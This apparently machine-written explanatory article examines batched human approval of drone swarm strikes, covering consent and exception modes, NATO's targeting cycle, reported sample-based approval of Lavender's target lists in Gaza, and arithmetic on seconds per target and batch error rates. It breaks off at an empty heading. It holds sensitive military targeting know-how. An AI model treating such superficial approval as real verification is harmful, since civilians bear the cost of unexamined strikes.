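# Batched approval of drone swarm strikes: one human decision for many targets

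## What a batched approval is

A batched approval is one human action that accepts or vetoes several planned strikes together. It arises in the control of drone swarms, which are groups of uncrewed aircraft, sometimes with ground or sea vehicles, that share information and divide tasks through software so that one person can direct many machines. The software draws up a set of strikes, each pairing a target with one or more drones. The person in charge sees the set on a screen and gives one answer for all of it, so one button press can decide a dozen engagements, where an engagement is a use of force against one target.

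People use the word "swarm" loosely. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, Robert Tollast argues that "single operator, multi-platform" is a better name for what exists today. In his view, swarms in the strict sense, whose members react collectively to new situations with nobody steering, have not been used on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems, report in *NATO Drones* (2026) that software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. These statements can both be true, because software that supports a mission may only navigate. A mass attack also doesn't have to involve a swarm. Ukraine sent roughly 100 drones against Russian airbases in June 2025, and each reportedly had its own pilot, according to the Lieber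 Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026). Batched approval needs only the arrangement Tollast describes, with one operator, many drones and a plan made by software.

### Why one person cannot fly them all

Most drones still need at least one trained operator each, who steers by remote control for all but the most basic tasks, according to a Breaking Defense (2026) article on the Pentagon's plans to change this. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) explain the difficulty with three nested control loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which means reaching waypoints on time and staying out of threatened or forbidden airspace. The outermost is the mission, in which a person watches the sensors and judges what they show. When an inner loop fails, the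 outer ones fail with it, so anyone who flies by hand has to attend to flying first. They can judge the target only with the attention they have left, and if they have a second drone to fly, there may be none.

The remedy is to automate the innermost control loop first and work outwards. Cummings and colleagues compared nine simulator studies, eight of uncrewed vehicles and one of air traffic control, and found that all nine used an autopilot for the innermost loop. Operators could manage about four or five vehicles when software also helped with navigation and a person approved its proposals in the mission loop. They could manage eight to twelve only when the software navigated on its own authority, subject at most to a human veto. The figure of twelve came from a study of simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles.

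These numbers are old, and most of them rely on expert observers' judgment that the operators performed acceptably. RUSI now puts the number of drones that one person can control at 100. But all such figures measure how many vehicles a person can manage, not how many targets a person can examine the evidence for. Better autopilots let one operator control more drones, but they don't shorten the time a person needs to study a picture of a lorry and decide whether it is a missile launcher.

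### From single drones to the group

As the number of drones grows, the operator stops commanding them one by one. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, explains that one person handling routes, near-collisions, objectives and lost radio links for each aircraft in turn will always be too slow, because the situation changes before they have dealt with every aircraft. The person therefore sets the aim and limits, handles exceptions and gives authorisation, while the aircraft handle anything urgent. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, imagined orders such as "disperse", "encircle" or "attack" given to the whole swarm.

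Several mechanisms can turn such an order into movement. Scharre lists a central planner that tasks every drone, a hierarchy of "squad" controllers, drones that vote or bid for tasks, and drones that only react to one another, as birds in a flock do. The choice matters for approval because a list of strikes on a screen requires the system to have a complete plan when the operator looks. A central planner has such a plan, but drones that only react to one another may not. Even a central planner may reassign drones to targets after the operator has answered, which is called re-planning.

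The largest demonstration of group control described in any detail was a scouting exercise, with no strikes. At Fort Campbell, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person directed 130 real robots and 30 simulated ones through a virtual-reality headset that showed them on a model of the terrain. In Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, Shane Clark of the contractor Raytheon BBN said the operator dealt with them "as a collective, not as individuals". To reduce network traffic, the robots processed their sensor readings on board and sent back only labels, such as "door" or "hazard", not the raw images. This makes sense for scouting, but in a strike swarm built the same way, the operator would see the word "launcher" and have no image to check it against.

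The United States is now developing group control for general military use. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wants software, which it calls an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, that lets people command a fleet in plain language by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Department of War announced on 19 November 2026 that it had advanced the programme. Breaking Defense adds that the user should, in theory, need no special training, so the person giving a batched approval may not be a specialist in reading drone imagery.

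### Consent, exception and silence

Designers have two standard ways to give an operator who no longer directs each drone a say in what the group strikes. In consent mode, the drones strike nothing until a person approves. In exception mode, the strikes go ahead unless a person vetoes them within a set time, called the veto window. The two modes are adjacent levels on the scale of automation that Cummings and colleagues use. In both, the computer proposes a single course of action, and they differ only in what happens if nobody responds.

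| | The operator presses the button | The operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent mode | All the strikes go ahead | No strike goes ahead |
| Exception mode | No strike goes ahead | All the strikes go ahead |

An operator who stays silent may have looked at everything and agreed, but may also still be reading about the third target when time runs out, be wounded, or have lost the radio link. A lost link is a realistic possibility, as *GURU* mentions American trials of cooperating aircraft that took place with communications offline. In consent mode, the drones hold fire in all of these cases and the opportunity is missed. In exception mode, they strike in all of them unless the designers have added a separate rule for a lost link. A log that records "no veto" is therefore poor evidence that anybody examined the targets.

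Consent mode may also have a deadline, for instance because the targets are moving, so a countdown on the screen is not enough to identify the mode. In consent mode, the proposal expires when the countdown reaches zero.

Veto windows can be very short. During the war in Iraq, the US Army ran its Patriot air-defence missiles in exception mode. Crews had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution, and if they did not, the system fired. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 without a veto from their crews, killing three people. These cases alone don't prove that exception mode was at fault, because Patriot is not a drone swarm and Cummings and colleagues also blame confusing, often incorrect displays and a lack of training.

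If every proposal needs consent, the operator must answer each one, and many drones produce many proposals. Cummings and colleagues warn that this can overload a person who supervises several aircraft. Exception mode reduces the load by treating silence as approval, while batching reduces it by applying one approval to many proposals. A designer can combine the two, so that the whole set goes ahead if the operator doesn't respond.

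### Flying, choosing and approving

The phrase "one operator controls the swarm" can refer to three jobs: who directs where the drones go and by what route, who or what software chooses the targets, and who approves the strikes. One person may do all three, or several people may divide the work. Scharre suggests that one controller could watch the condition of the vehicles while another sets goals and a third approves the use of force. A system can also treat the drones as a group for one job and individually for another, and descriptions of real systems tend to mislead on this point.

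Ukraine uses group flight without group approval. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes for the whole group that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, which electronic warfare can jam. The operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission. The ministry credits the technology with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month. Its account covers cargo flights, so nobody approves a strike. If an armed unit divided the work the same way, the operator would control each drone manually in the final minutes and make a separate decision for each one.

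In a typical Swarmer strike mission, as The Decoder describes it, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two drones with explosives follow. The operator selects the target area and authorises the attack, and the drones then coordinate which of them will strike and when. According to the company, the drones can also set the order of attacks and adapt when a battery runs low (Cherevko, 2025, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*). Fink and Westlake write that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage.

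When an operator confirms a particular vehicle, the software's choice of which drone to send and when is mostly a matter of scheduling. But if the operator confirms only an area, something other than the operator chooses which vehicle to strike.

A live-fire test in Florida came closer to a batch. Auterion (2026), the company whose software ran the drones, announced that one operator had commanded three of them to destroy three separate targets simultaneously. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, and the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach. Auterion did not specify whether the operator gave three authorisations or one. A weapons reviewer should ask about this first, and the answer depends on the system's design. As Burak Oktenli argues in the Lieber Institute article, engineers and commanders settle where the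 human decision sits long before the swarm flies, and a commander cannot later find a decision that the system never required.

### The duties of precaution

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the care that an attacker owes to civilians. Its main duties apply to each "attack", a legal unit that may cover one engagement or several. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. Under the rule of proportionality, they must refrain from any attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would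 be excessive. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006), written by a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, adds that the attacker must update the information if time passes between the decision and the attack. These duties do not require certainty, and they apply to a commander who uses a swarm just as they do to one who orders artillery fire.

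### Twelve strikes, 60 seconds, one button

An invented case shows where these duties and a batched approval may conflict. A swarm's software has planned twelve strikes and displays them on one screen. The operator has 60 seconds and a single button for all twelve. Pressing it releases the strikes in consent mode and stops them in exception mode. Nine of the strikes are sound. The other three are unsound, or not yet sound, each for a different reason.

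Target 7 is a civilian lorry that the software has wrongly classed as a launcher. This is a failure of verification, and someone who looked closely at the evidence might catch it, if the screen shows the evidence and not just the label.

Target 9 is a military objective beside an occupied house. A perfect classifier would pass it, but the strike requires a judgement about proportionality, and perhaps a smaller warhead or another angle of approach.

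Strike 11 is acceptable only if strike 10 has succeeded. Suppose strike 10 is meant to destroy an anti-aircraft gun, and drone 11 has to cross a village to reach its own target. If the gun survives, it may shoot drone 11 and its warhead down among the houses. Studying the strikes more carefully within the 60 seconds would not help, because strike 10 has not happened yet. A person or mechanism must be able to hold back strike 11 after the batch is approved.

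In consent mode, an operator who notices the lorry must either press the button and destroy it or give up nine sound strikes, possibly while enemy launchers among those nine targets prepare to fire. The operator wants a partial veto, which would remove some strikes from the batch and let the others proceed, but a single button does not offer one.

Judging such an arrangement therefore requires answers to three questions. Does bundling the strikes eliminate per-target scrutiny, meaning a person's separate examination of the evidence for each of the twelve targets? Can the operator cancel one strike without losing the rest, and without the software sending another drone to the same place? And does each attack satisfy the law, or only the batch as a whole?

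## Establishing what was checked before the single approval

How much the operator has to do in those 60 seconds depends on what other people did beforehand. Suppose that analysts spent two weeks gathering evidence on each of the twelve targets, a lawyer reviewed every file, and a general approved the list this morning. The operator mainly has to check whether anything has changed. Suppose instead that image-recognition software found all twelve objects in the last five minutes. The screen may look the same, but nobody except the operator has judged any of the targets, and in exception mode, an operator who stays silent may not have judged them either.

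Batches fall into three main types, depending on what people checked before approving them. People may have examined every target on the list, or examined a sample and accepted the rest because the sample looked good. Or they may have approved only a description and a place, such as armoured vehicles on a particular road, and sent weapons to find whatever matches.

### Lists of individually examined targets

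NATO examines targets one by one through an elaborate procedure called the joint targeting cycle. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the cycle as a series of filters, each of which leaves fewer candidates. The full version, which NATO calls deliberate targeting, has six phases and deals with targets that planners know about in advance, such as a warehouse that may hold missiles.

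The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body, first decides which sets of targets may enter the process. If missile stores are among them and the commander's guidance calls for striking them, analysts look for specific stores, such as a warehouse. They record what the warehouse is, where it is and what happens inside, then assess how much it matters to the enemy. When the file meets the required standard, the warehouse goes onto the Candidate Target List.

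The next step is quality control, in which staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible. An old photograph or an unreliable informer could stop the warehouse from advancing as a target at this stage.

During validation, reviewers consider whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective and whether a strike would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may use its weapons. Depending on the result, the warehouse goes on the Joint Target List, a Restricted Target List if special conditions apply, or the No-Strike List.

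Once validation has made the warehouse eligible for a strike, staff nominate it and rank it against the other validated targets by how much destroying it would serve the commander's objectives. They work out which weapon would suit it and assess whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If the commander approves, the warehouse joins the Joint Prioritized Target List, which goes to the subordinate command that will carry out the strike.

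The last check is positive identification. Just before the attack, the people carrying it out must confirm that the building in view is the one the commander approved. They can do this by eye, with electronic sensors or by other means.

Militaries treat it as routine for a commander to approve the prioritised list with one decision, which is a kind of batched approval. This is defensible because somebody has examined a file on every target and because the commander's signature does not release a weapon. Somebody still has to identify each target separately before striking it. The operator of a swarm may have neither safeguard. Pressing the button may release the weapons directly, and software may do the positive identification while the drones are in flight.

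This process could catch two of the three unsound strikes in the invented case. Quality control, validation and positive identification would each give someone a chance to look at the picture of the civilian lorry labelled "launcher". Staff should notice the occupied house beside target 9 when they assess civilian harm. But the process would probably miss the problem with strike 11, because each target can be sound on its own while the danger comes from the order of events during the attack.

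### Targets that turn up too late

A launcher that appears on a road this afternoon cannot go through the full deliberate targeting cycle. NATO handles it by dynamic targeting, a faster procedure for targets that planners did not detect, locate or select in time for that cycle. Staff apply the same criteria less formally as they find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess the object. Sari quotes American joint doctrine, which states that such targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail".

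Many of a swarm's targets are likely to be of this kind, since the main reason for giving one person 60 seconds to decide on twelve strikes is that the targets may move. A reviewer therefore can't infer much about a particular batch from the fact that a force uses the joint targeting cycle. The reviewer has to ask which procedure each target went through, and when, because a shed validated as a target on Monday may be empty by Thursday. Whether a place on the list discharges the legal duty of verification is a separate question.

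It also matters how much of the earlier examination people did themselves. Militaries now use AI at every stage from discovery to execution, according to Sari, although no existing system automates the whole process. The Pentagon's Project Maven detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora (the Gospel) reportedly cross-references telecommunications, imagery and location data, for example to check that a suspect telephone number is at a particular address. Quality control is harder to automate because deciding whether a source is credible takes judgement. Sari notes that some of these tools inform a decision that remains open, while others may leave the operator little to do but confirm.

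A file can contain several checks that all rest on the same evidence and so amount to one opinion. If an image classifier flags a lorry as a launcher, and the drone later uses the same classifier to confirm this, the second check is likely to repeat any mistake in the first.

### Lists accepted on a sample

A military can also examine some of the targets and trust the rest. The best-known allegation of this concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Lavender was an intelligence system, not a swarm. According to published accounts, it produced names, other software tracked the people to their homes, and aircraft bombed the homes. It is relevant here because of how a list of tens of thousands of people came to be treated as approved.

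*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that in earlier wars, an officer who wanted to authorise killing one person had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find out where he lived, and establish in real time when he was at home. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) drew on the same six officers and on people who had developed targets in previous wars, who described discussing the decision to treat someone as a target before a legal adviser signed it off.

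That was manageable for a few dozen commanders. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank, and the old procedure could not supply names fast enough. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets. The prime minister asked why not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

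Abraham's sources said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. Its developers trained it on information about known militants, and it searched the rest of the population for similar characteristics, such as patterns of communication. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's targets. They found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then gave general permission to use its lists. From then on, officers did not have to find out why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, they checked only that the target was a man, often by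 listening to a voice. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

On this account, every target still got its own approval, so a reviewer who looked only at the interface would have counted dozens of separate human decisions a day. But the general permission mattered most, because it covered thousands of people nobody had yet looked at, including some the system had not yet marked. A batched approval can therefore happen weeks before anyone presses a button, in a memorandum about how far officers may trust a list.

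The Guardian describes that permission in slightly weaker terms, reporting that the army approved Lavender's sweeping use as a "target recommendation tool". Abraham's sources, however, said officers had to treat its output essentially as an order. The difference would matter in an inquiry because an officer can reject a recommendation.

### What the sample could and could not support

Checking a sample is a reasonable way to learn how often a system makes mistakes, and factories do it when they accept deliveries of screws. But the officers' account suggests several reasons why this sample could not justify what followed, even apart from the number of wrong names that a 10 per cent error rate implies.

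First, the figure applies only to the list from which staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A lower threshold lets in people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate probably rises. B. added that the army sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The army would have needed a fresh sample after every such change to keep the 90 per cent figure meaningful.

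The definition of "Hamas operative" also affects the sample check. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people who checked the sample used the term as loosely, they may have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

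The remaining check was also poorly suited to catching the likely errors. B. said most mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. Checking that the voice on the phone is male takes 20 seconds and cannot catch any of these mistakes. It catches only the rarer case in which a woman has the phone.

Finally, the sample measured whether people belonged to Hamas, but not whether the target was in the house or who else was there. Abraham reports that on several occasions the target was not in the house when it was struck, because officers had not verified his location in real time, a check that NATO calls positive identification. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, a limit that applied to the whole class of targets.

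Some of the officers defended the method. One said there was no time in war to examine every junior militant, so the army accepted the errors and civilian deaths that would result. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since people under pressure also make mistakes, and hurried officers might have been wrong more than 10 per cent of the time. But to support it, the army would have needed to measure the officers' error rate on the same cases, and the officers cited no such measurement. It also does not follow that the army had to choose between the two methods, since an officer who knew that phones changed hands could have used the 20 seconds to find out who was holding the target's phone.

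### What Israel denies, and what others have established

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In its statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions, and that its procedures require them to assess military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually.

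The accounts differ partly because the IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both may be accurate if the officers ignored the directives or treated a 20-second check as an independent examination. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, found the two accounts "at least partially consonant" and identified the central issue as what happens after the machine's initial assessment.

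The IDF's denial that it uses AI to identify militants is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said the military first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool is either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The tool learns from people the military already suspects, then searches for similar people among everyone else, whose status is unconfirmed. According to Abraham, the officer insisted in the same lecture that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

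The existence of a system that rates people is well supported, but the account of how the army approved its lists rests on testimony. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The sample, the 90 per cent figure and the 20 seconds come from the six officers, so the Guardian's report does not independently confirm them. More witnesses have since come forward. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduces a documentary built on the testimony of people who took part in the bombing. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the film features 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel and also draws on earlier investigative reporting. That makes it harder to dismiss the original story as the complaint of a few officers.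 But the witnesses remain anonymous and one of the directors is the journalist who broke the story, so an outsider cannot check the sample.

In an opinion essay, Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, a signature for every strike "tells us remarkably little" about whom the army is killing or why. This is true of a signature alone, but it would be much more informative with a record of what evidence the officer had open and what the officer was asked to decide.

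### How a swarm could come to rely on a sample

A military could adopt a swarm's target list in the same way without intending to copy Lavender. For example, testers might show the image classifier several hundred photographs of vehicles and find that it labels 95 per cent of them correctly. The commander might then tell operators they may rely on the labels. An operator who approves twelve strikes based on those labels would not have examined any of the targets, and would be relying on a trial held months earlier on different vehicles.

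A reviewer would want to see that trial. If the photographs came from a desert range in summer, they are weak evidence about vehicles under trees in winter. If they contained no civilian lorries with long cylindrical loads, the trial did not test for the mistake behind target 7. The classifier's settings also matter. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each label. An operator who lowers the minimum score to get more targets does what B. described, and so does an engineer who updates the software without repeating the trial.

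The swarm case is also harder because there may be less time for checks. In the officers' account, hours or days could pass between marking a name and bombing a house, and people chose the weapon in between. That left time for further checks, even if officers did not always use it. A swarm might classify a vehicle, add it to the batch and strike it within a couple of minutes.

### Categories and areas

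In the remaining kind of batch, the operator has no list of objects to examine. The operator approves a category, such as enemy armoured vehicles, and an area, and the weapon attacks whatever it finds there that fits. Sari says autonomous weapons are widely assumed to work this way, matching what their sensors detect against a profile that people give them rather than defining their own sets of targets.

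Some munitions have worked this way for decades. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American cluster bomb designed to stop columns of tanks, carries ten submunitions with four small warheads each. The bomb opens above the area, and the submunitions descend and throw out the warheads, which scan the ground with infrared sensors. When a warhead detects something that resembles a suitable vehicle, it fires a metal slug down into it. One release can lead to up to forty shots, and the pilot does not choose a vehicle for any of them.

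Brimstone, a British missile, has a single warhead, so an aircraft must fire one for each vehicle it aims to hit. In the original version, a radar seeker searches after launch for returns typical of armoured vehicles, and the crew can limit where the search begins. A crew can therefore fire a salvo at a column without assigning each missile to a particular vehicle. A later version added laser guidance, so someone can mark the exact vehicle to hit. Because Brimstone can be used against either a category of target or an individually chosen one, its name in a weapons inventory does not show which the crew approved.

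Both weapons show what a person can usefully check before releasing weapons against a category of target, though neither is a swarm in the sense used here. The crew can check that the area contains enemy armour, that it doesn't contain a road full of civilian traffic, and that the sensor can distinguish between the two. A crew that has watched a tank column for ten minutes may know nearly as much as if it had examined each tank. It knows much less if it releases the same weapon into a valley where it expects tanks based on intelligence alone.

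These checks hold only while the scene stays the same. The older munitions search a limited area for a short time, so a bus is unlikely to drive into it between release and impact. The chance is much greater when a group of drones can circle over several villages for an hour. An operator who followed the older practice of looking at the area once before launch would be relying on information up to an hour old for the last strike.

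Sari also points out that a weapon carries far less processing power than a deployed headquarters has, and he expects weapons to perform only some selection tasks for the foreseeable future. They can match an object against a profile near the end of the process, using selection work that people or other systems have already done. If people have not done that work, the drone cannot make up for it, because it has no access to the informer's record or to last month's photographs of the same farm.

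Most systems of this kind have so far been used against targets that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles, in places with few civilians. The standard example is the Phalanx gun, which defends ships. Sari expects machine learning to extend such targeting to more kinds of targets and settings. A lorry on a road is harder to identify as military than a missile diving at a ship, because civilians use lorries too.

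If the operator in the invented case approved a category, there would be no picture of target 7, the lorry, to study at the moment of approval, because no drone would have found it yet. Even the most careful operator could not catch the error by taking more time. Someone would have to catch it before the launch, by asking what else in the valley looks like a launcher, or after the launch, by looking at each object as a drone found it. This is one reason Sari argues that the duty to verify a target continues after the operator activates the weapon.

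A single batch can mix all of these. Five of the twelve strikes might target warehouses from the prioritised list, six might target vehicles that a classifier labelled this morning, and the last might send a drone to hit any launcher in the valley. If the interface displays them as twelve identical red diamonds, the operator cannot see where to spend the 60 seconds. The warehouses may need only a glance, but the operator needs to check the pictures of the vehicles, and the map of the valley before approving the launcher strike. A designer could help considerably by showing beside each diamond who last examined the target and when.

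### Where today's swarm systems fall

Auterion's live-fire test, in which one operator used three drones to destroy three targets, comes closest to a list of individually chosen targets. i-HLS's *How Small Drones Are Learning to Strike Together* reports that the operator selected the targets on a screen, then delegated the attack to the company's Nemyx software. The drones were fairly simple quadcopters that each ran their own copy of the software and exchanged information about their positions and targets.

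A person picked out three objects, but the public accounts do not show what the operator could see of each one or how long the operator looked. A test like this would not necessarily reveal a weakness in how the operator examined each object, because on a range where staff have set out the targets and cleared everyone away, an operator can approve all three without examining anything and still be right.

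In the swarm i-HLS describes, another drone can take over a failed drone's target after the approval, without any outside command. The target stays the same, but a judgement that depended on the first drone's direction of approach might no longer hold. If communications fail entirely, each drone continues towards its assigned objective. Commanders can also arm or disarm the entire swarm instantly, which gives them a last check on the whole batch, but presumably only while the drones can still receive the order. Operators should therefore be confident in the target list when they approve it, since jamming could remove the chance to reconsider.

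It is harder to tell what the operator checks when using Swarmer's software, because The Decoder says the operator approves an area, while Fink and Westlake say the operator confirms a target. They may be describing different missions, or the same one in different words. If the Russian position is a dugout that analysts have watched for days, approving the area is nearly the same as confirming the target. The two differ if the position is a wood that vehicles drive in and out of, since the vehicles there may change after the operator approves the area.

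The public descriptions do not make clear what the operator sees between the reconnaissance flight and the strike. The published count of combat missions does not show how many targets each strike had, or how often an operator rejected one. An official with access to Swarmer's mission logs could answer the question fairly quickly by comparing the point or area the operator marked with the object the drones hit.

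Even less is public about the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU launched the programme in January as a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. Companies complete increasingly difficult "sprints" and drop out if they fail one. The software must accept orders by voice, text or touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a partner in the challenge, said that the human must always keep a "clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". According to Newsroom America's report of the November announcement, the evaluation covered how well operators could task, manage and understand the vehicles.

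Neither announcement explains how a person would approve a strike, or whether the software would handle strike approvals at all. A commander might say, "Stop the launchers in this valley from firing before dawn," which names a category of target, an area and a deadline. The software could send drones over the valley, then show the commander pictures of four launchers to approve one at a time. It could instead present the four as a batch, or pass the order to the drones and let them attack whatever matches. The order would be the same in all three cases, and the commander could honestly claim to have understood the plan.

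The Department of War has promised to publish the results of the challenge when it ends. A ranking of the companies will be less useful for assessing the software than a worked example that starts with a spoken order and shows every point at which a person looked at a target before a drone struck it.

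## Calculating how much attention each target receives

Sixty seconds divided among twelve targets is five seconds each. The operator in the invented case has less, because reading the map and pressing the button also take time. If those tasks take 15 seconds, 45 seconds remain, or 3.75 per target. Earlier checks can leave more time for the targets that still need examination. Suppose analysts examined five of the twelve, all warehouses, that morning, and the operator spends one second on each to see that nothing has changed. The other seven targets then get nearly six seconds each.

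The same calculation works for any batch. The average time for each target that nobody has properly examined is the time left after the fixed tasks and quick checks, divided by the number of those targets.

The result is an average, and operators may not spread their time evenly. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), a study of displays for supervising several small drones, one expert reported having time to read the details for only one drone. An average of five seconds per target could mean 30 seconds on each of two targets and none on the other ten.

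Developers may instead cite the "fan-out", which *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality control table, describes as an estimate of how many drones one person can control. It compares how long a drone stays busy on its own with how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone works for five minutes between instructions and each instruction takes 20 seconds, one person can handle about fifteen drones. This estimate assumes that the drones need attention in turn, but in a batch, all twelve targets need it within the same minute.

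### How long people take to judge a picture

The closest measurements come from other kinds of image work. In *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, Rhodes, Cowley and colleagues (2021) asked 417 paid online workers to mark every object of a given type, such as a helicopter, in satellite images. The median time per image was 7.85 seconds, but some images took much longer, which raised the mean to 16.74. The mean is the better guide to a batch because one slow target leaves less time for the others. Twelve images would take 94 seconds at the median time and 201 seconds at the mean. Some of that difference may come from workers who looked away from the screen.

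Even at this pace, the workers missed 32 per cent of the objects. Their only training was three practice images before each set, and they had to find each object themselves, whereas a swarm's software would point the operator to it. But they only had to recognise a type of object, not work out whether a lorry belonged to an army or a farmer.

Other experimenters fixed the time at ten seconds. In *Individual differences in learning correlate with modulation of brain activity*, participants watched simulated video from a Predator drone and had to decide whether a red pickup truck was among five parked vehicles. In *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (Büttner, Führer and colleagues, 2026), ten people had ten seconds per image to find anyone visible in thermal pictures from mountain rescue work, where a person was typically about ten pixels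 high. All ten did better than the best automatic detector. Ten seconds can therefore be enough to usefully examine a difficult picture, at least when the task is only to tell whether someone is there.

Breast screening is closer to a strike decision in that trained people make a serious judgement about each case. According to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for a British trial, readers examine the mammograms of about two women a minute, usually in batches of 30 to 50 without a break. Each batch is a queue, and every woman in it gets her own decision from two readers.

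| Task | Seconds per item | Time for twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people or a vehicle in drone images | 10 (the experimenters' limit) | 2 minutes |
| Searching satellite images, with little training | 16.74 (mean) | 3 minutes 21 seconds |
| Checking a name on Lavender's list | 20 (one officer's account) | 4 minutes |
| Reading mammograms | 30 (average) | 6 minutes |

Each of these tasks would take more than a minute to do twelve times. The 45 usable seconds would be enough for four drone images, or for one woman's mammograms and half of another's.

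Military figures for speed are harder to interpret than those for a lone swarm operator, because several people may share the work. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that US Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. The targeting cell that Probasco describes had roughly 20 people, and if all of them did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the American targeting platform helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but how closely each was examined can't be estimated without knowing how many people were involved and how much work they had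 done beforehand.

### The chance that a batch contains an error

If each of the *N* targets in a batch independently has a probability *q* of being wrong, the probability that all of them are right is (1 − *q*)^*N*, and the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

| Error rate per target | 1 target | 4 targets | 12 targets | 24 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 11% | 21% |
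| 5% | 5% | 19% | 46% | 71% |
| 16% | 16% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

*q* should be the error rate that remains after all earlier checks, in the conditions where the swarm will fight. The 5 per cent figure is only an example. The 16 per cent figure comes from Tech Brew, which reports that human analysts identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time in US military testing as of 2024, while Maven's software did so about 60 per cent of the time. Those tests measured basic recognition, such as telling a truck from a tree. People will probably discard many such mistakes before anyone plans a strike, so a finished target list should have a lower error rate, and the developer should have to show how much lower.

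With a single button, the operator can reject a bad strike only by rejecting the whole batch. The formula also shows that, at an error rate of 5 per cent, an operator who noticed every mistake would have to reject 46 per cent of twelve-target batches. About three-quarters of these would contain just one bad strike and eleven good ones, which puts pressure on the operator to approve the batch.

Splitting a large batch doesn't by itself reduce the number of errors. Twenty-four targets with a 5 per cent error rate contain 1.2 wrong ones on average, whether the operator sees them in one batch or in six. Smaller batches help if the operator gets a full minute for each, because that gives more time per target. Vetoing a smaller batch also cancels fewer sound strikes.

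### Errors with a common cause

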